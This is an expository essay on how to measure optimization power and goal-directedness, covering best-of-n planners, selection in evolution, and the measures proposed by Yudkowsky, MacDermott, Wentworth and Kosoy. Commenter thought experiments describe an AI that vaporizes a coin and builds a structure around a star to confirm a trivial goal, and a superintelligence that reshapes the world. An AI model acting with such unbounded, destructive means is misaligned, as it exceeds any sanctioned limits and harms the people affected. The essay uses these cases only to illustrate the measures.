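Adding samples has limited benefit when there are disturbances. The paper's bound on the average deviation has one term that fades with time and three that remain. The first remaining term comes from the disturbances, and the second from the small chance of drawing a bad set of samples at each step. The third comes from MPPI's approximation, and more samples remove only part of it because a temperature above zero also introduces bias. Under moderate disturbances, the object's average distance from the target after 35 steps (position and velocity combined) was 1.65 with 50 samples and still 0.92 with 500.

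### Bits spent on staying in place

A controller that has reached its target still has to keep choosing. If the broom's deviation grows by a factor of 1.5 each step and a disturbance then shifts it by up to 1 cm in either direction, a controller with two options per step can keep the deviation within 4 cm. In each step, growth raises this limit to 6 cm, the choice halves it to 3 cm, and the disturbance brings it back to 4 cm. The controller uses one bit per step, 0.58 to undo the growth and 0.42 to undo the last disturbance. After a hundred steps it has used 100 bits, and the broom is no closer to upright than before. If the controller stopped choosing, the deviation could exceed a metre within seven steps.

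With n well-placed options, the range settles at 1/(1 − 1.5/n) cm, which is 2 cm for three options, 1.6 cm for four and 1.18 cm for ten. It cannot fall below 1 cm, because each disturbance arrives after the choice. Going from two options to ten adds 2.3 bits per step and reduces the range by 2.8 cm, while going from ten to a thousand adds another 6.6 bits per step and reduces it by less than 2 mm.

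Natural selection also uses bits to keep a genome from degrading. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* considers two parents with 16 offspring, of whom two survive to reproduce. Cutting 16 possibilities to two takes three bits of selection per generation. The essay estimates about one bit per generation for mammals, and argues that most of it removes harmful mutations. If copying errors occur once per hundred million DNA bases and each takes one death to remove, one bit per generation could maintain only about a hundred million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes.

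The essay's simulation contradicted the 25-megabyte estimate. An addendum reports that the amount of information the simulated population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which might allow the whole human genome to be meaningful. The author withdrew the estimate but kept the limit on selection per generation.

Researchers have also disagreed about how quickly information can accumulate. In 1995, Robert Worden argued for a limit of a few bits per generation. In a 2003 textbook, David MacKay calculated that a sexually reproducing population with a genome of G bits can gain on the order of √G bits per generation, or about ten thousand for a genome of a hundred million bits. Part of the explanation is that the limit for a single chain of choices doesn't apply to a branching family tree. If half of all offspring get to reproduce, selection can at most double the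 odds of any kind of parent. A child with one parent inherits the result of one such choice, while a child with two parents inherits the results of two, plus four more from its grandparents.

In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, Watkins measures the information differently from MacKay, by imagining a prisoner who breeds fruit flies to send a message. The prisoner can only choose which flies reproduce, and a friend outside catches one of the released flies and reads its genome. The length of the longest message that gets through reliably is the amount of information selection can maintain against mutation.

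Let u be the chance that a mutation flips any one element of the genome, and suppose that half of the flies reproduce. If the genome is short enough that more than half of the offspring have no mutations, selection can keep every element correct. The limit is about 0.69/u elements, or 693 bits for u = 0.001. A very long genome can hold more information under sexual reproduction, even though each element is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Watkins's formula gives about 0.115/u², or 115,000 bits at the same u, provided that the population is larger than about 250.

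Watkins's version without sex is almost the same algorithm as a warm-started best-of-n planner. Each generation consists of N mutated copies of one parent, and the best copy becomes the next parent. Mutation makes the average copy slightly worse than its parent, while choosing the best of N makes up the loss. When the two balance, Watkins finds that the information maintained grows as (log N)/u. We can fill in the constant using the earlier approximation √(2 ln N) for the gain from the best of N, which gives

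(log₂ N)/u bits

This is the count ceiling for one generation multiplied by 1/u, as if each bit of selection lasted 1/u generations before mutation erased it. With ten copies and u = 0.001, the formula gives 3,322 bits, and the more accurate gain of 1.54 standard deviations gives about 1,700. Once the population reaches that level, the total stops rising, even though selection still keeps one copy in ten every generation.

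## How does the sample count relate to optimization power measured by outcomes?

Outcome-based optimization power depends only on how unlikely an equally good result would have been by default, not on how the system works. If a planner is certain to reach a result after T choices, each among n sampled candidates, that result is worth at most T log₂ n bits. This bound requires the default to be the reference planner, which picks its candidates at random. Against other defaults, a device that compares no candidates can score dozens of bits.

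### How small a target

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky ranks all possible outcomes in a preference ordering. Optimization power, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. If a drone can land on any of eight pads, which its owner ranks from worst to best, landing on the second-best pad scores two bits because two of the eight pads are at least that good. The best pad scores three bits and the worst scores zero.

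Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, by Matt MacDermott and co-authors, uses a default distribution instead. It gives the probability of each outcome if the system does not act, or takes some standard action. The power of an outcome x is then

OP(x) = −log₂ Pr(an outcome at least as good as x, by default)

If the wind alone would carry the drone to one of the two best pads once in 64 flights, landing on the second-best pad counts as six bits of optimization power. When an action has uncertain results, its optimization power is the average number of bits over its possible outcomes.

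Yudkowsky also describes the number as a measure of how surprising the result would be to someone who believed that no optimizer was present, so a high number is evidence that there was one. A commenter pointed out that this depends on what an optimizer would have done. If any optimizer would have reached at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against one, even though chance alone would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

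### Better by how much?

A ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose there are three pads, equally likely by default and worth 0, 3 and 4 points. A drone that always lands on the middle pad scores log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits. A second drone that lands half the time on the best pad and half the time on the worst averages 0.79 bits. The second drone has more optimization power but averages 2 points per flight, compared with 3 for the first.

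Stuart Armstrong raised a similar objection in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). The measure shows how hard a solution is to find, but not how good it is. If an AI's solution takes ten thousand more bits to find than the human one but is only slightly better, Armstrong wrote, the AI is "not one to fear". A commenter replied that this is a property of the problem being solved. If half of all solutions achieve at least 99% of the maximum value, one bit is enough to find one of them, and another hundred bits can add at most 1% of the maximum value.

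MacDermott and co-authors tried to account for how much better some outcomes are than others. Utilities represent the strength of preferences, but their zero point and scale are arbitrary. So the researchers set the zero point at the worst outcome. They then replaced the default *probability* of doing at least as well with the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good.

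If the eight pads are equally likely and worth 0 to 7 points, the second-best pad now scores log₂(28/13) ≈ 1.11 bits. But the result depends on which outcome counts as worst. Adding an imaginary ninth outcome that is worth −1,000 points and never happens raises the score for the same landing to 2.00 bits. (Under MacDermott and co-authors' formula, such an addition brings back Yudkowsky's count, although they wrote that it could make the measure arbitrarily low.) The formula also has a problem at the top of the scale. If the best pad is worth 1,000 points instead of 7, landing there scores 0.03 bits instead of 2, because that pad already supplies nearly all of the default expected utility.

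Another approach, due to Wentworth, turns utilities into probabilities by giving an outcome of utility u a probability proportional to 2ᵘ. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the expected number of bits needed to encode the outcome under that distribution, and each extra unit of expected utility saves one bit. But doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits saved without changing the preferences.

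In a follow-up, MacDermott's group showed that these difficulties are hard to avoid. They listed six conditions for a utility-based measure. It should vary continuously, not depend on the scale or the zero point of the utilities, be zero if expected utility does not change, and be higher whenever expected utility is higher. The power of a gamble should also be the average of the powers of its outcomes. They proved that any measure meeting all six is just rescaled expected utility, such as the gain in expected utility divided by the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes.

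Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the last condition. In his proposal, an action gets credit for the *smallest* KL divergence from the default that could have produced an equally good average result. Pointless changes to the drone's behaviour therefore earn nothing, and a separate term subtracts bits if the result is worse than the default. If the drone gets through a window in a quarter of default flights and half of planned ones, the proposal gives 0.19 bits. It puts the default distribution first in the divergence, so a drone that always got through would score infinitely many bits. With the actual distribution first, as in the earlier sections, the same drone would score two bits.

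### From candidates to outcomes

For a best-of-n planner, T choices can make any event at most nᵀ times as likely, and this leads directly to a limit on outcome-based power. Let the event be that a run turns out at least as well as some quality g. If the planner achieves this with probability q and the reference planner with probability r, then q ≤ nᵀ r. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log₂(1/r) ≤ T log₂ n + log₂(1/q)

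The left-hand side is the outcome-based power of quality g, with the reference planner as the default. The right-hand side consists of the count ceiling and an allowance for luck, which is zero if the planner always reaches g.

For example, suppose a planner chooses among ten candidates three times per run and reaches quality g in half of its runs. Quality g is worth at most 9.97 + 1 ≈ 11 bits, so the reference planner must reach it at least once in 2,000 runs on average. The inequality also gives a minimum number of choices. If a planner reliably achieves a result worth 100 bits against its reference planner, it must have made at least 31 choices among ten candidates.

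A lucky run can score far more than the count ceiling, but the average can't exceed it by much. The reference planner scores s bits or more with probability at most 2⁻ˢ, so the real planner does so with probability at most nᵀ2⁻ˢ, or 1 where that is larger. The average score is the area under the curve of these probabilities. The flat part contributes T log₂ n and the falling tail contributes 1/ln 2, so

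average power ≤ T log₂ n + 1.44 bits

The extra 1.44 bits are the average score of a single random draw. One choice among ten candidates therefore averages at most 4.76 bits, and the best of ten independent draws comes close, with an expected surprisal of 4.23 bits.

In 2012, a commenter suggested treating a system that may not be a planner as if it drew N options at random and kept the best, then finding the N that best explains the result. The density of the winner's quantile u is N uᴺ⁻¹, as derived earlier, and for a given u it is highest at N = −1/ln u. For a good result, this is close to 1/(1 − u), the reciprocal of the default chance of doing as well. The logarithm of N is then almost exactly Yudkowsky's measure. A 10-bit result corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,000 random options.

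Outcome-based power is thus roughly the logarithm of how many random tries it would take to match a result, while log₂ n is the logarithm of how many candidates the planner compared. The two are close when a single choice among independent candidates determines the outcome and the score ranks the candidates correctly.

### Bits over a distance

A planner usually aims at something well beyond its own output, such as where a parcel ends up next week. Wentworth proved that, measured by KL divergence, optimization can only be lost on the way. Let M₀ be the planner's output, M₁ the part of the world it directly affects, M₂ the part that M₁ affects, and so on. Compare two distributions over M₀, one with the optimizer and one from some reference, and assume that the rest of the world works in the same way in both cases. Then

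D(M₀) ≥ D(M₁) ≥ D(M₂) ≥ …

This result is the data-processing inequality, applied once per layer. The earlier proof for a robot's noisy movements also works here, because each layer leads to the next in the same way with or without the optimizer. A reader recognized the result from a standard information theory textbook, which presents it as a version of the second law of thermodynamics.

Another reader tested the theorem on an online game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second. A player supplies at most 36 million bits in an hour. Any event the player can reliably bring about in that time, however spectacular, must therefore have at least a 2^(−36,000,000) chance of happening under random inputs.

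One commenter objected to the reference used in that conclusion, because a game receives no inputs, rather than random ones, when the player walks away. Compared with a certainty of no inputs, a single keystroke has an infinite divergence, so the inequality still holds but no longer limits anything. Another commenter thought the choice of reference was outside the scope of Wentworth's work, and compared it to the question of where the probabilities in statistical mechanics come from. Wentworth agreed. A best-of-n planner at least has a reference that an engineer could build and run, by replacing its comparison of scores with a random pick.

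A few bits of optimization can have large effects. A commenter imagined sending a remote server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then reshapes the world. The message is short, so the sender has applied little optimization. Wentworth agreed, but added that the sender would need more bits to choose the superintelligence's goal.

Another objection was that the proof needs each layer to come causally after the one before it, which distance in space does not guarantee. Suppose a planner always opens a valve, while the reference opens it half the time. An open valve fills a distant tank, and a gauge beside the planner shows correctly 90% of the time whether the tank is full. The valve and the tank each carry one bit of divergence, and the gauge carries 0.53. In order of distance from the planner, the layers are valve, gauge, tank, and the divergence rises from 0.53 bits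 at the gauge to 1 at the tank. In causal order they are valve, tank, gauge, and the divergence never rises. Wentworth replied that one can write a causal chain in either direction, but that does not fix the proof, because the probability that the tank is full, given the gauge's reading, depends on how often the planner opens the valve.

### Results without candidates, and candidates without results

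A thermostat compares a temperature with a setting and switches a heater on or off. It doesn't generate or score alternative plans, yet it keeps a room in a state that would be unlikely without it.

Suppose the weather shifts a room's temperature every hour by a random amount, up to 1 °C in either direction, and these shifts accumulate. A simple linear controller measures the deviation from the target each hour and heats or cools by exactly that amount. Only the latest shift remains, so the room always stays within 1 °C of the target. With the controller off, each further hour multiplies the chance that the room has stayed within that range by about 0.78. The chance that it stays there for 100 hours is about one in 70 billion, so the controller achieves 36 bits of outcome-based power.

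As a planner, this controller has n = 1, so its count ceiling is zero bits. The inequality still holds, because it compares the controller with a planner that picks at random from the same candidates. With only one candidate, the two always take the same action, so staying in range counts for zero bits. The 36 bits are measured against a different default, a room without the controller. They come from the way the controller's action depends on the measured temperature, not from selection.

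Conversely, a planner can do a lot of selection without affecting the outcome. If a drone's motors have come loose from its propellers, its planner can still choose among ten candidates 50 times a second, which is at most 166 bits per second. The drone stays on the ground whichever plans are chosen, so its position reflects zero bits of optimization.

A system can also work hard toward a goal that leaves little room for optimization. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power its checks that the coin is gone. By the outcome measure, it has achieved about one bit of optimization, because the coin already had an even chance of not coming up heads.

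### When the default is to do nothing

An engineer may want to know how much better a robot does with its planner than with its motors switched off. Let d be the probability of reaching quality g under that default. Then

log₂(1/d) = log₂(1/r) + log₂(r/d)

The sample count n limits the first term on the right, as before, but not the second, which reflects how much more often the reference planner succeeds than the default does.

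The same split applies to any other default. Suppose uniformly random motor commands get a drone through a window once in a million flights, while one in ten plans proposed by a trained network gets through. A planner that draws ten of the network's plans and keeps the best succeeds in 65% of flights. Measured against random commands, getting through counts as 19.9 bits of optimization. The proposal distribution contributes 16.6 of these bits, and the choice among ten plans contributes only 3.3. Someone who attributed the whole result to selection would conclude that the planner had compared hundreds of thousands of candidates.

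If the default never succeeds, the total number of bits is infinite. For example, a humanoid with its motors off can't get up from the floor, so measured against that default, even a clumsy success counts as infinitely many bits, whatever the sample count.

The second term can also be negative. Leaving a drone parked keeps it undamaged, so a flight that ends without damage scores zero bits against that default. If random plans from the proposal distribution crash the drone 999 times in 1,000, the same flight scores 10 bits against the reference planner, all of which went into offsetting the danger created by taking off.

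Knowledge can serve the same purpose as a good proposal distribution. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared Einstein with a village idiot who has learned the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can bring about outcomes that Einstein can't, because the right action comes to mind. Yudkowsky made the related point that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did their work once, while the computer has to search afresh in every game. Likewise, the 16.6 bits in the drone's proposals come from training before the flight, and they help again on every flight.

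Choosing a default can be difficult even without a planner. Yudkowsky gave the example of a friend who drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict the turns but can predict the arrival. To measure the friend's optimization power, we would compare the friend with a driver who turns at random at every junction. Demski found that baseline artificial, because the visitor expects the friend to reach the airport whichever turns they take. To construct it, we would have to ignore the fact that the driver has a destination but keep everything else the visitor knows. Demski suspected that an algorithm for doing this would first have to detect the agent. In that case, we could use the measure to check whether something is an agent, but not to find agents in the first place.

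A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two equally easy-to-press buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. If the default is a random arrangement of the world, pressing the first counts as vastly more bits of optimization than pressing the second. If the default is a random press, the first counts as one bit and the second as zero. The commenter also noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that finding the right default distribution is the whole problem, because it must already contain whatever makes one task harder than another.

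### Effort and power

Some of the first readers of Yudkowsky's measure objected that it ignores the number of trials. One complained that it depends mostly on the size of the problem space. Armstrong later illustrated this dependence with a machine that has to print the smallest number it can. It prints 0, which scores 33 bits if the printer has room for ten digits and 66 bits if it has room for twenty. The score is higher with the larger printer because there are more ways to do badly, although the task is no harder.

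In reply to a similar comment, Yudkowsky said that "how much effort something takes" was a different quantity from the one the measure describes. Effort depends on who is searching, since a problem that defeats one method may be trivial for another, as chess might be for a sufficiently advanced mind. By design, the measure does not depend on the search method.

Another commenter tested this with two tasks that each require 10 million bits of output. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may be the same, so only two strings are valid and success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the output has to be an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits. But the second task is much harder, since a few lines of code solve the first. Yudkowsky answered that the first looks easy only because people see the short program at once, and that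 it would be harder than the second for someone who could only submit random strings to a black box.

When the argument resumed under Armstrong's post, a critic said that the measure gives full credit to exhaustive search, a brainless method. Armstrong replied that the measure already accounts for limited resources, because an AI that faces destruction in a year and spends that year listing possibilities achieves nothing. The critic objected that the same program would then get different scores for running ten minutes and ten years. Armstrong answered that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm in the abstract. A planner's ceiling in bits per second also depends on the whole system, since it rises on a faster computer.

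In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky considered dividing optimization power by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson had objected that such a ratio makes little sense, and Yudkowsky agreed that it was naive. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, the ratios are equal, but the second mind may be much better designed. By comparison, when best-of-n planning makes a single choice among independent candidates, doubling the computation raises the total from 40 bits to 41, and reaching 80 bits would take about a trillion times as much computation as reaching 40. Yudkowsky concluded that it might only be possible to rank systems that use the same resources.

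A later commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished *power* from *effort*, or "optimization pressure". An observer can judge power from results, while effort is roughly the number of rounds of search times the computation each round takes. For the humanoid's planner, a round takes 230 model evaluations (ten candidates times 23 steps). The count ceiling differs from both power and effort. Using ten times as many candidates per round takes the same effort as running ten times as many rounds, but the first adds 3.3 bits to each round's ceiling and the second multiplies the whole run's ceiling by ten.

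Some theoretical work makes power a setting of the optimizer, which avoids the choice of units. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), an optimizer with power k turns an initial distribution into a more concentrated one. At k = 0 it leaves the distribution unchanged, and as k grows without limit, the expected value approaches the highest possible. Keeping the best of n samples by a correct score meets both conditions whether k = log₂ n or k = n − 1, so they don't show that a logarithm is the right scale.

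### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Two other measures deal with some of these problems by looking at a system's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. Vanessa Kosoy's *goal-directed intelligence* depends on how complex a policy has to be to perform as well as the one in question. Let C be a measure of complexity that combines the length of a program with the logarithm of its running time and other resources. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of beliefs such that every policy that does at least as well has

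C(policy) ≥ C(U) + (complexity of the beliefs) + g

The subtraction keeps a policy from scoring highly just because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. Such a function exists for any policy, but it is as complex as the policy, so g stays near zero. Kosoy noted that if the utility function and beliefs are fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's measure, with policies as the outcomes and a default that makes complex policies exponentially rare.

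Because running time enters as a logarithm, a brute-force search over k bits adds about as much complexity as writing those k bits into the program. A choice among n candidates likewise counts as log₂ n bits. However, g depends on the simplest policy that performs as well, so a long search doesn't raise a planner's g if a short formula would do. The string of 10 million alternating bits and the linear temperature controller both have a low g for this reason.

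In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead test how well a goal predicts a system's decisions. To calculate their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, they build a family of model policies for a given utility function, each as random as possible while still achieving a certain expected utility. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the decisions than a uniformly random policy does, measured in log probability.

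In their example, a mouse knows whether some cheese is to its left or its right. It scores one bit if it always goes towards the cheese, and 0.28 bits if it does so 80% of the time. Multiplying the utilities by a constant doesn't change the score, because the family of models covers every level of competence. This avoids the problem of scale that made Wentworth's conversion fail.

The highest possible score is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options in each decision. If we count each pick among n candidates as a decision, this is T log₂ n, the same as the count ceiling. A planner reaches it only if its picks are the unique best ones for the goal or the unique worst, since a system that perfectly avoids a goal scores as high as one that perfectly pursues it. A planner whose actions have no effect on the goal scores zero, so the drone with loose propellers would score zero despite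 its 166 bits per second. A thermostat can score up to one bit for each decision to switch its heater on or off, even though it doesn't compare any candidates.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff while wind pushes it off course. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it. Yudkowsky's measure also gives lower scores for easier goals.

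The result depends heavily on which variables the goal may refer to. For example, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Random wandering then reaches the black hole as well as any plan could, and whether the mouse counts as pursuing that goal depends on how the modeller describes its choices. They conclude that such a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.
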